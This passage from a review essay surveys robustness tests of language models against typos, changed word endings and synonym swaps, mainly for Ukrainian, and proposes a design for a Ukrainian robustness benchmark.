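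3. It picks a letter in the word. It never picks the first letter, and it picks the last one twice as often as the second.
4. It deletes that letter, replaces it with a neighbour from the same row of the keyboard, inserts an extra letter after it, or swaps two letters. Insertions make up about 15% of the errors and the other three types about 28% each. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, since such slips often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.
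5. It halves that word's chance of being picked again, then repeats the process until the text has enough errors.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked natural. Each saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a simpler program that ignores the keyboard. In English, raters judged an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 from the simpler program. In Russian, the figures were 9.7 and 7.7, though fewer than half of the Russian raters were native speakers. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did no better than the simpler program.

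Ukrainian is not among the 12 languages, and the closest of them to it is Russian. Adding Ukrainian would require a keyboard layout that marks which hand types each key, and a list of number words, which is far less work than building a synonym dictionary.

### When a typing error produces a correct form

Deleting the last letter of колір машини ("the colour of the car") gives колір машин ("the colour of the cars"), which is also grammatical. If MulTypo supported Ukrainian, its settings would put about 27% of the errors in машини on the last letter, and 28% of those would be deletions, so roughly one error in 13 would produce машин. English has such cases too, as when "cars" loses its "s", but far more Ukrainian words mark grammar in the last letter or two.

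Replacing a letter is less likely to cause this problem. Many Ukrainian case endings differ in a single vowel, as in машина, машину and машини, but no row of the standard Ukrainian keyboard has two vowels side by side, so hitting the next key by mistake would usually produce a non-word. A tester could look up each altered word in VESUM, a large dictionary of Ukrainian word forms, and set aside any that are valid. Otherwise, the test would count some correct changes of answer as errors.

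Even a harmless typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar subword tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that this tends to be a bigger problem for tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens than for those that use smaller pieces.

### What the errors did to 18 models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The five tasks were reading comprehension, multiple-choice exam questions, school maths, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last task was the least affected, and Qwen's scores on it hardly changed at a 10% error rate. Maths scores fell much more, with Qwen's dropping from about 40% to 27% at a 70% error rate.

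The table shows how much of its score each family lost at a rate of 10%, averaged over the tasks available in each language. A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
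| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin script. The averages across the three model families mostly fit this. Scores fell by 2.2% in English, 4.0% in German and 4.1% in French, compared with 9.3% in Hindi and 11.3% in Bengali. But Qwen's scores fell less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English.

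Russian lost 10.8% on average, even though models are trained on a great deal of Russian text. Its inflection could be one reason. Greek is also richly inflected and lost only 3.8%, but the comparison is unreliable because the maths set, where typing errors hurt most, has no Greek version. The Russian result is only a rough guide for Ukrainian, especially as the loss ranges from 4.7% to 15.8% depending on the model family.

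Each model came in a base version and a version with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. The tuned versions scored higher on clean text but often lost at least as many points to errors as the base versions did. Tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48% to 33% on maths at an error rate of 40%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may make models more brittle, but the evidence is thin because they compared drops in points even though the tuned models had started higher. For models of different sizes, they instead compared the share of the score lost, which was 3.7% for the largest Gemma model and 9.9% for the smallest.

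### Typing errors in Yorùbá

Commercial chat models have trouble with typing errors too. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 2,400 altered versions of 50 questions in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language with over 40 million speakers. Yorùbá marks tone with accents, so a missing accent can turn ogún ("twenty") into ogun ("war").

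Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's comprehension score was 4.8 at an error rate of 10% and 2.2 at 40%. At 40%, Gemini declined to answer 59% of the questions, GPT-4o 38% and Claude 35%. Errors did much less harm in English translations of the same questions, though the study shows English results only for Gemini.

These rates are much harsher than MulTypo's because they apply to letters instead of words. At 40%, a five-letter word has about an 8% chance of staying intact. Human readers might fail on many of these questions too, but the study didn't test any people. The 10% rate is closer to ordinary typing, and at that rate all three models still scored 4.8 or 4.9 for comprehension.

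### Swapping the endings of English words

A second kind of test keeps each word's lemma and changes only its inflection. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) examines whether language models perform poorly for people who learned English as a second language or speak a non-standard dialect. Its program, Morpheus, goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives of a sentence one at a time. It tries every form of each word, keeps the one that worsens the model's output most, and stops when the model fails completely.

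In one example, Morpheus changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model correctly answered "2018" to the original question but found no answer in the passage to the changed one.

On questions with an answer in the passage, BERT's F1 score fell from 81.2 to 57.5. An English-to-French translation model fell from 43.2 to 20.6 BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Choosing the forms at random lowered the scores only to 74.1 and 30.4, so much of the loss came from searching for the worst case. Native speakers from the US thought 14% of the altered questions were unlike anything a person would write. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the program finds errors that lower a model's score, which are not necessarily the ones learners make.

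Some further training repaired most of the damage to question answering. The attack had lowered the score of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, from 88.5 to 69.5. After one pass through training texts with altered word endings, SpanBERT scored 86.8 on clean questions and 82.8 against a new attack.

In Ukrainian, a search like this would have many more forms to try. English "new car" has only a singular and a plural, while the forms of новий and машина make 140 combinations. A larger drop in Ukrainian could therefore be due simply to the program making more attempts.

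### The first test on Ukrainian endings

Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021) applied such a test to Ukrainian in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*. They trained models to translate talks from 11 languages into English. For each sentence, they made 50 versions with random endings and kept the one that damaged the translation most. They took the word forms from UniMorph, a multilingual collection of inflection tables, and from a program trained on it. The last column of the table shows how much the translation changed relative to the original sentence.

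| Language | Training sentences | BLEU before | BLEU after | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 208,000 | 25.64 | 11.70 | 1.03 |
| German | 168,000 | 34.15 | 31.29 | 1.82 |
| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 25.83 | 25.66 | 2.96 |
| Czech | 103,000 | 29.35 | 26.58 | 2.11 |
| Slovenian | 19,000 | 11.53 | 10.48 | 3.23 |

The Ukrainian model's score fell by less than 1%, while the Russian model's fell by 54%. The program had managed to alter very few Ukrainian sentences, so the small drop doesn't show that the Ukrainian model was robust. In Russian, the program typically changed five words per sentence. Jayanthi and Pratapa attribute the difference to the size of the UniMorph dictionaries, not to the languages.

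The noise ratio corrects for the number of changes:

$$NR = \frac{100 - \text{BLEU}(t, \tilde t)}{100 - \text{BLEU}(s, \tilde s)}$$

Here $s$ and $\tilde s$ are the original and the altered sentence, and $t$ and $\tilde t$ are their translations. A ratio of 1 means the translation changed as much as the sentence did. By this measure the Ukrainian model was much less stable than the Russian one. Jayanthi and Pratapa find that the ratio falls as training text grows. But the four languages with the fewest altered sentences, including Ukrainian, have four of the five highest ratios, so the ratio may depend on how much of the text the program altered.

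Swapping endings can also reverse a sentence's meaning. In the study's Russian example, "The coach fully supported the player" came to mean that the player supported the coach, because the two nouns swapped cases. The same happens in Ukrainian if Тренер підтримав гравця becomes Тренера підтримав гравець. A model is right to translate the new sentence differently, but the test lowers its score for doing so.

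Jayanthi and Pratapa also tested real mistakes from texts by learners of Russian and German. They corrected everything except the errors of inflection, then compared each text's translation with that of its fully corrected version. The match was 85.8 out of 100 for Russian and 89.6 for German, and most of the differences they inspected were justified. The same two translation models had lost 52% and 31% of their scores under the attack, so learners' mistakes seem much less harmful than the worst combination a program can find.

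No one is known to have repeated the Ukrainian test with a larger dictionary, although VESUM would remove the main obstacle. In related later work, *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) disturbs up to 400 sentences per language to see how much masked language models depend on word order and word forms. In *MORFES* (2026), Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues test how well open models inflect Modern Greek. A model they had developed themselves did best.

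### 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences

A minimal pair is a correct sentence and an incorrect one that differ in a single grammatical point. English has had a large set of them, BLiMP, for some years. A multilingual successor, MultiBLiMP, includes Ukrainian but tests only whether the verb agrees with its subject. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, a paper for a conference in November 2026, adds five other points of grammar and usage and keeps subject–verb agreement as a control.

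The researchers filled sentence templates with forms from pymorphy3 for the three kinds of agreement. For the rest they used hand-compiled lists of names, verbs and calques (here, expressions copied from Russian). They judged correctness by the official 2019 orthography and published usage guides, and left out points on which the guides disagree.

Two of the researchers, both native speakers, checked 368 of the pairs without seeing the answers. They agreed on 98.1% (Cohen's kappa 0.963). They also removed four pairs that contrasted two words for "probably". The agreement is very high, but it would have been more convincing from raters who had not helped to build the test.

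### Two ways to score a pair

The first method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the two sentences. A sentence's score is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The model gets the pair right if the correct sentence has the higher score, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Because the score is a total, it tends to favour sentences with fewer tokens, so the researchers also report the score divided by the number of tokens. In the second method, they label the sentences A and B, ask the model which is correct, and compare the probabilities it gives the two letters.

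The table averages results over 19 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Six are from the Gemma family, five from Qwen2.5, five from Llama 3, and three had extra training on Ukrainian. All but the last two example errors are invented.

| Point tested | Pairs | Correct and incorrect form | By total probability (%) | Per token (%) | By question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb (control) | 300 | вона читає, not *вона читають* ("she reads") | 95.1 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
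| Adjective and noun | 300 | нова машина, not *новий машина* ("new car") | 86.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 |
| Numeral and noun | 300 | п'ять машин, not *п'ять машини* ("five cars") | 84.5 | 83.9 | 75.6 |
| Case after a verb | 60 | дякую вам, not *дякую вас* ("I thank you") | 76.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Calques from Russian | 184 | протягом року, not *на протязі року* ("during the year") | 77.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Vocative | 300 | Олеже, зайди, not *Олег, зайди* ("Oleh, come in") | 15.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 |

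Most models strongly preferred the incorrect nominative to the vocative, the case used only for addressing someone. This is likely because names appear in the nominative throughout ordinary text. Vocative forms are also 0.46 tokens longer on average, which contributes to the preference.

The results depend heavily on how the probabilities are compared. Lapa-12B, one of the models with extra Ukrainian training, scored 56% on the vocative by total probability and 95% per token. The researchers treat the second figure as proof that the model has learned the case. But dividing by the number of tokens can favour a longer word, because its second piece may be almost certain once the first has appeared. For example, if the nominative sentence has a total log probability of −24 over six tokens and the vocative one has −24.6 over seven, the nominative scores higher on the total but the vocative scores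 higher on the average, by −3.5 to −4.0. It is hard to tell from either figure alone which form the model prefers.

The models had little trouble with most calques, scoring below 50% on only seven of the 46 expressions. In those seven, they preferred a form that many Ukrainians use. For example, they chose підняти питання ("to raise a question") over the recommended порушити питання.

### The order of the answers

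The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two sentences the second time. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, while random guessing would do so in about 50%. These ten almost always gave the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. Only four models, all instruction-tuned, chose the same sentence both times in more than 60% of pairs.

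The paper concludes that for inconsistent models the question method mostly measures a preference for one position. That is true of a single answer, but the scoring largely removes such a preference. If $c$ is how strongly the model favours the correct sentence and $b$ is how strongly it favours the letter A, its margin for the correct sentence is $c + b$ in one order and $c - b$ in the other. The researchers average the two:

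$$\frac{(c+b)+(c-b)}{2} = c$$

With $c = 1$ and $b = 5$, the model answers A both times, yet the average still counts the pair as correct. Gemma-3-12B scored 84.6% on this average but was consistent on only 19% of pairs, so its answer to a question asked only once is nearly useless. A model with no knowledge of grammar should score about 50%, so the 84.6% probably does reflect some knowledge. However, the preference for one option may vary in strength between pairs, and any remaining variation adds noise to the score.

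### What Ukrainian training changed

Two of the Ukrainian-trained models can be compared directly with the model each started from. Accuracy by total probability rose from 80.1% to 88.9% for Lapa-12B and from 76.6% to 86.8% for the smaller MamayLM. Lapa-12B got 164 pairs right that its starting model had got wrong, and got 37 wrong that the starting model had got right.

The vocative accounts for most of the gain. Scores on it rose by 29 points for Lapa-12B, or about 88 of the 127 pairs gained overall, and by 26 points for MamayLM. Scores on calques rose by 10 and 17 points respectively. Neither model improved at choosing the case after a verb, though a modest change would be hard to detect with 60 pairs. Scores on subject–verb agreement stayed at or near 100%, leaving little or no room for improvement.

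Training on more Ukrainian text helped least with phrases where Ukrainians themselves often depart from the norm. The multilingual models chose the standard порушити питання ("to raise an issue") in 16% of cases, and the Ukrainian-trained ones in only 25%. For складати іспит ("to take an exam"), the figures were 41% and 92%.

### Why knowing grammar is different from being robust

A model passes a minimal-pair test by treating two sentences differently, but to pass a robustness test it must give both the same answer. A good assistant should be able to identify Олеже as the correct form and still respond the same way to a user who writes Олег.

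Grammatical knowledge should help when an ending carries meaning. A model that ignored endings would seem robust if a tester changed them at random, but it would misread Тренера підтримав гравець ("The player supported the coach") as saying that the coach supported the player. Knowing the grammar also doesn't guarantee stable answers. Lapa-12B had the highest accuracy of the 19 models when scored by total probability, but when the two sentences in a pair were swapped, it never chose the same sentence in both orders. Swapping them is a robustness test too, since the order shouldn't affect which sentence is correct.

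| Test | Resources needed | What it detects | Available for Ukrainian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Synonyms, an inflection tool, a check on meaning | Dependence on particular words | Yes, since July 2025, but many replacements are faulty |
| Typing errors | Keyboard layout, typing habits, a list of number words; for Ukrainian also a dictionary of word forms | Sensitivity to misspelled words | Not in MulTypo |
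| Changed endings | A dictionary of word forms, a check on meaning | Sensitivity to grammatical mistakes | Barely: Jayanthi and Pratapa could alter few sentences |
| Minimal pairs | Grammar rules, sentence templates, native-speaker raters; access to probabilities for the first scoring method | Preference for correct forms, which is not robustness | Yes, 1,444 pairs |
| Answers in a different order | Any multiple-choice test | Preference for an answer's position | Yes, with the same 1,444 pairs |

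## Why few such tests exist and what a Ukrainian benchmark needs

The lack of dictionaries and the rules of grammatical agreement make a Ukrainian robustness test harder to build, but they don't fully explain why so few people have tried. Both known synonym tests for Ukrainian have the same first author, Volodymyr Mudryi, and nobody is known to have rerun either, though doing so would take little effort. A team in China has built a robustness test for Tibetan, which has far fewer resources than Ukrainian. Part of the gap therefore comes from what researchers choose to work on.

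### Is Ukrainian still a low-resource language?

Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020). They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia articles as a measure of unlabelled text. The lowest class, "the left-behinds", has almost no data of either kind. The next four are "the scraping-bys", "the hopefuls", "the rising stars" and "the underdogs". The highest class, "the winners", includes English and has plenty of both.

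Ukrainian is classed as a "rising star", a category that *Eval-UA-tion 1.0* (Hamotskyi, Levbarg and Hänig, 2024) describes as languages with a thriving online community and enough text to train models, but too few labelled datasets. Polish, Czech and Russian are one class higher.

The more recent Kobza corpus gives reason to doubt that Ukrainian is short of text. It contains nearly 60 billion tokens (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, *Proceedings of the Fourth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Workshop (UNLP 2025)*, 2025). Even at three tokens per word, that would be about 20 billion words, six times the 3.3 billion used to train the English BERT. But Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl's abstract still counts Ukrainian among the languages underrepresented in training data. Ovcharov's *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports that Ukrainian makes up 0.5% of mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text that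 contains 2.4 times as much Polish and 18 times as much Russian. At the 2026 UNLP workshop, one paper called Ukrainian "low-resource" and another called it "mid-resource".

The two sides are partly counting different things. The Kobza corpus adds raw text, which Ukrainian already had in fair supply according to Joshi and colleagues. It doesn't directly supply the labelled texts and synonyms that a test needs, but Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl used it to train Modern-LiBERTa, a Ukrainian masked language model that might propose better replacements than the multilingual model in the first Ukrainian test.

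Arabic suggests that abundant data alone doesn't lead researchers to build robustness tests. Joshi and colleagues place it among the "winners", the languages with the most resources, and it has several language models of its own, but a 2026 paper on Arabic robustness describes the subject as very understudied.

Researchers tend to work on problems for which someone has already prepared a dataset and a leaderboard. Six of the 20 papers at UNLP 2025 came out of one competition on detecting manipulation in Telegram posts, to which 22 teams submitted 595 runs. Only one paper tested robustness to synonyms, and it took some of its texts from that competition.

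### What Ukrainian benchmarks measure instead

Most Ukrainian benchmarks measure accuracy on unaltered text. Eval-UA-tion, from May 2024, has three parts. In one, the model chooses among six words to fill a gap in a short story. In another, it picks the title of a newspaper article from ten similar ones. The third has simple questions about words and sentences, such as which of two words is longer. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, scored 97% on the stories, compared with 94% for people.

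The third part contains most of what a robustness test needs. It asks the same question in several ways, for example which of two words is longer, which is shorter, and both again with the words in reverse order. LMentry, the English benchmark it is modelled on, also measures how robust models are to such changes. Hamotskyi and colleagues recorded every variant in their data but left the analysis to others. They report only averages, which can hide a serious weakness. For example, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 71% on word length, which it could have done by answering 92% correctly when the right word came first and 50% when it came second.

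The title-matching task comes in two versions, one with the numbers in each article and title replaced by "X". With the numbers masked, Mistral-7B's score fell from 86% to 75%, and GPT-4's only from 97% to 96%. The numbers are useful clues, and people also did worse without them (84% instead of 88%), so a lower score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model is fragile.

UA-Legal-Bench, from May 2026, uses 2,000 Ukrainian court decisions to test 11 models. The easiest of its five tasks is to classify cases as civil, criminal, commercial or administrative, and every large model got at least 96% right. The hardest is to predict a case's outcome from its facts. Ovcharov scores this task with macro-F1, which gives each possible outcome equal weight, and the large models scored between 23% and 41% without worked examples.

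Ovcharov also checked whether the results were stable by changing the instructions and the year of the decisions, but did not change the wording of any decision. Two models predicted outcomes with two versions of the Ukrainian instructions. One model's score differed by 0.7 points between the versions, and the other's by 2.1. With English instructions, one model scored 5.3 points lower and the other 5.8 points higher. Both models were two to three points less accurate at naming the type of case on 200 decisions from 2020 than on those from 2024.

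The outcome task also shows why a robustness test needs balanced labels. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy, 62%, because it answered "granted" in nearly all the cases where that was correct and in most where it wasn't. It recognised no guilty verdicts. A model like this would probably seem very robust to synonyms, since it almost always gives the same answer whatever the text says.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* is motivated by uses such as customer service and automated correspondence, and examines whether models write standard Ukrainian. In customer service, it matters just as much whether the model can handle the Ukrainian that customers write.

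### No robustness test at UNLP 2026

None of the 22 abstracts in the *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference (UNLP 2026)* reports a test of whether a model keeps its answer when the wording of a text changes. Their subjects include translation, speech recognition, sign language, grammar correction and disinformation. That year's competition, on answering questions about documents, attracted 15 teams and 513 runs. One study added different news sources to the models' input before asking them to forecast events in Ukraine, but that information ought to affect the answer.

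The work closest to robustness testing is a collection of Ukrainian paraphrases by Fesenko, Dydyk-Meush and Mudryi. They searched news sites for headlines about the same event and kept pairs that were similar in meaning but worded differently. Human reviewers found that these pairs varied more in vocabulary than paraphrases written by a language model, but that the model's paraphrases generally kept the meaning better.

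Such pairs could serve as a robustness test almost as they are. A model that sorts headlines by topic should put both members of a pair in the same category. Journalists wrote both, so the tester wouldn't need a synonym dictionary or an inflection program. Someone would still have to check the pairs, because two headlines about the same event can stress different facts. For example, one headline about sanctions might belong under business and the other under politics.

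### What Arabic researchers built

Arabic has had robustness tests since at least 2019. In 2024, Alshahrani and colleagues replaced Arabic words with suggestions from AraBERT, an Arabic masked language model. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26.93% for a classifier built on AraBERT and by almost 5% for two older types of network.

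In a July 2026 paper, Alajmi and colleagues test five models that label tweets as positive or negative. They call the paper the first of its kind, but it cites at least four earlier Arabic studies, and all six of its attacks come from work on spam filters that two of the three researchers had already published. It does cover more kinds of alteration than the earlier studies it describes.

Several of the attacks use features of Arabic. One adds diacritics, the small vowel marks that Arabic writers usually leave out. Others swap letters that differ by a single dot, imitate dialect spellings or replace one conjunction with another. Of the remaining two attacks, one replaces words with AraBERT's suggestions and the other rewrites whole sentences with a summarisation model.

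Adding diacritics cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2%, while MARBERT, a model pretrained partly on tweets, still got 94% of its answers right. AraBERT's 2% is far below the roughly 50% that guessing between two labels would give, so the attack program probably kept trying diacritics until the answer changed. The training tweets had no diacritics, and a filter that removed diacritics from incoming text would presumably stop most of these attacks.

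Rewriting whole sentences lowered accuracy by an average of 76 points. This figure is doubtful because Alajmi and colleagues describe no human check of the altered texts. The rewritten tweets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 to the originals, and some may no longer express the opinion the model was supposed to detect. Alajmi and colleagues also explain that diacritics can change a word's meaning.

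It reports that defending a model by training it on altered texts made training take 25% to 40% longer and lowered accuracy on clean text by one or two points.

### A multilingual model did best in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five models on classifying the sentiment of Bangla texts. They used two English methods, TextFooler and BAE (which, like BERT-Attack, takes replacements from a masked language model), and added three attacks of their own. These paraphrase the text, translate it into English and back, or replace single words with suggestions from XLM-RoBERTa. They also replaced the English sentence encoder with LaBSE, a multilingual one.

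The table shows the share of correct answers that three of the attacks overturned.

| Model | Pretraining | Translation and back (%) | TextFooler (%) | BAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | Indian languages | 12.8 | 20.6 | 40.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | about 100 languages | 23.1 | 29.9 | 50.5 |
| IndicBERTv2 | Indian languages | 21.9 | 33.0 | 57.7 |
| BanglaBERT | Bangla | 23.4 | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| BanglishBERT | Bangla with code-mixing | 26.3 | 39.6 | 64.2 |

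The two Bangla models did worst. Ukr-RoBERTa, the only purely Ukrainian model in the first Ukrainian test, also had the largest average drop under TextFooler. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL benefits from its broad vocabulary of subword tokens, but they didn't test this. BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT share a pretraining method, ELECTRA, so their poor results could come from the method instead of the language. IndicBERTv2, another multilingual Indic model, was only slightly more robust than BanglaBERT.

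These figures come from models that had extra training on altered texts. A comparison with models without this training was still under way, so the study can't yet show how much the training helped. Ahmed and colleagues ran everything once, on a single consumer graphics card, and had no human raters check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. They point out one paraphrase that counted as a success although it had changed the meaning.

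Their word-replacement attack barely worked in the main comparison, so judging by it alone would have made all five models look almost perfectly robust. It succeeded on only 0.2% of texts there, compared with 26% to 31% against one untreated model. Extra training seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because TextFooler still succeeded 32% of the time after the same training.

### Human approval for every Tibetan text

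Of the three projects, only the Tibetan one, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), made human approval part of the test.

1. They trained Tibetan-BERT, an existing Tibetan model, to classify news titles by topic and sentences by sentiment.
2. They attacked it with three methods that replace syllables or words. One uses vectors, one a masked language model and one a database of syllables that look alike.
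3. A program discarded any altered text in which the number of changed characters exceeded 10% of the text's length.
4. Three people scored each remaining text from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the look or meaning of the original. The text entered the benchmark only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.
5. They ran newer models, the CINO family, on the approved texts.

The three CINO models scored 56.1%, 55.7% and 57.3%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the models' accuracy on the original texts or the number of texts in the benchmark. It also omits how long the rating took and how often the raters agreed. Developing the attack methods alone took three earlier papers, published between 2023 and 2025.

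Cao and colleagues also recommend repeating the process whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. They argue that texts that fooled earlier models may not fool a new one, so a fixed benchmark will gradually stop revealing weaknesses.

They also mention replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, which would suit Ukrainian well. The Cyrillic letters а, е, і, о, р, с and х look the same as Latin letters but are different characters to a computer. A tester could replace some of them in a review with the Latin versions. No reader would notice, and the meaning and grammar couldn't change.

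### Translating an English test

Translating an English robustness test, such as AdvGLUE, costs less than building a new one. The translated test would have the same questions and labels as the original, making it easy to compare languages. UAlign, a set of moral questions presented at UNLP 2025, used machine translation to create matching English and Ukrainian texts. The six models tested on it performed differently in the two languages.

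Translation can undo the alteration, though. *Cross-lingual Text Classification Transfer* (Dementieva, Khylenko and Groh, 2024) translated an English collection of formal and informal sentences into Ukrainian. One informal sentence contained "u seen funnier" and "makes me laff". The translation has normal spelling and the polite form of "you", and "makes me laff" became "makes me senseless" (робить мене безглуздим). A translated typing-error test could lose its errors in the same way. UAlign's translations also went through grammar-correction models, which would remove deliberate mistakes.

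Translation can also erase the difference between synonyms. If "flawless" and "spotless" both become бездоганний, the original and altered reviews will be identical in Ukrainian. A study of *Animal Farm* at UNLP 2026 suggests that this could happen often. Chaplynskyi and colleagues compared seven human translations into Ukrainian with three by AI systems. The AI translations were very close to one another, had a vocabulary about 18% less varied than the human ones and used 2.6 times fewer diminutives. Such translations would probably leave out many of the rarer words that a synonym test needs.

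Translation may also introduce unintended changes. In Bangla, translating texts into English and back overturned 14% to 18% of an untreated model's correct answers. If a program translates the original and the altered text separately, it may phrase the rest of the sentence differently each time, and the tester can't tell which difference changed the answer. In the study by Dementieva and colleagues, native speakers approved 90% of a sample of translations. A robustness test needs both texts in a pair to be right, and at that rate only 81% of pairs would be if errors were independent.

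A model's score on translated text can also be a poor guide to its performance on text originally written in Ukrainian. Dementieva and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. XLM-RoBERTa scored 82% on translated pairs but 48% on pairs made mostly from existing Ukrainian texts. Mistral, prompted without any training on the task, scored 56% on the translated pairs and 71% on the others, so which model scored higher depended on the test set.

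They attribute XLM-RoBERTa's fall to a difference in subject matter, which is plausible because the translated pairs come from picture captions, like the model's training pairs, while the others come from laws, fiction and other sources. The second set is also flawed because pairs with different labels come from different sources, so a model could partly guess the label from the style. The result shows that a translated test can mislead, but it doesn't show how much of the gap was caused by translation itself.

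Even a perfect translation wouldn't test Ukrainian agreement, because a translator would write two correct Ukrainian sentences, and the test would never include the errors Ukrainians make with endings. Translation works better for changes that don't depend on wording, such as reordering the answers to a question or adding an irrelevant sentence.

### A specification for a Ukrainian benchmark

A Ukrainian benchmark should start from texts that Ukrainians wrote, so that translation errors don't count against the model. One suitable collection is UAReviews, from UNLP 2026, which has 11,580 Telegram posts and reviews of government services, labelled by emotion and by the writer's intention. Texts written by a language model are a poor substitute. Hamotskyi and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro write 117 stories, and only 72 were usable even after people corrected them. The models often gave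 a noun the gender of its Russian counterpart. Old news is also less suitable, because models have probably seen it in training.

The synonyms need to be checked for word sense to avoid repeating the error that turned Formula 1 teams into "commands". A language model could choose among dictionary synonyms, as in Mudryi and Laba's hybrid method. Pairs of headlines about the same event would add wording that neither the dictionary nor the model provides.

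The program must also correct every word that agrees with the replacement, or a grammatical error may mislead the model instead of the replacement itself. Hamotskyi and colleagues had similar trouble generating the options for their story questions. They rejected 25% of the questions, about half of them for language errors such as the non-existent word *комаревом*. For questions built from templates, they solved this by writing a sample number in capitals, as in На ПЕРШОМУ місці ("in FIRST place"). The program then puts every other number in the same form. For ordinary sentences, a pipeline by Nahurna and Romanyshyn from UNLP 2025 might be a useful start. It switches the gender of job titles and rewrites the sentence to match, using language models and human review.

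A Ukrainian benchmark should count one replaced meaning as one edit, however many endings change with it, so that the attack isn't weaker than in English. The Tibetan limit on changed characters would be even worse than a limit on changed words. Він купив нову машину has 21 characters, so the limit would allow two changes, but the correct version with автомобіль is five characters longer. Such a limit suits misspellings and lookalike letters but would exclude most synonyms.

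Several people should rate every altered text, because most of the replacements that reviewers examined in the first Ukrainian test were invalid. The Tibetan rule that all three raters must approve a text is strict but effective. Suppose that a share $v$ of the texts is valid, and that each rater independently approves a valid text with probability $a$ and an invalid one with probability $b$. The share of valid texts among those that pass is

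$$\frac{v a^3}{v a^3 + (1-v) b^3}$$

With $v = 0.4$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, about 98% of the texts that pass are valid, compared with 75% if a single rater decides. A benchmark of 1,000 texts would then need about 3,400 candidates and 10,000 ratings, which would take about 170 hours at one minute each. If better synonyms made 90% of the candidates valid to begin with, the rating would take 76 hours, less than half as long.

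A benchmark should report how often its raters agreed alongside its results. A UNLP 2026 study of translation quality found that professional translators agreed more when they gave one overall score than when they scored fluency and accuracy separately. They also became more lenient as the session went on. A robustness test still needs separate answers about grammar, meaning and the correct label, but it should report agreement for each and show each rater the texts in a different order.

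A matched English set would show whether Ukrainian is harder for a model than English. In the picture-search study, translated captions may have put Ukrainian at a disadvantage. To avoid this, the developers could take half the texts from Ukrainian and half from English, and have people translate each half into the other language. Native speakers would then choose and approve the synonyms separately in each language. If translation put one language at a disadvantage, the results for the two halves would differ.

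Finally, the benchmark should change as models do, or it will become too easy for newer models. One part should stay fixed and contain valid alterations chosen without reference to any model, so that scores remain comparable from year to year. Another part should come from new attacks on current models. Every result should appear alongside the model's accuracy on the original texts, which the Tibetan study does not report.

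UNLP's competitions would be a natural place to run such a test. In 2026, teams submitted their programs without seeing the test questions, and the same arrangement would keep the altered texts hidden from developers.
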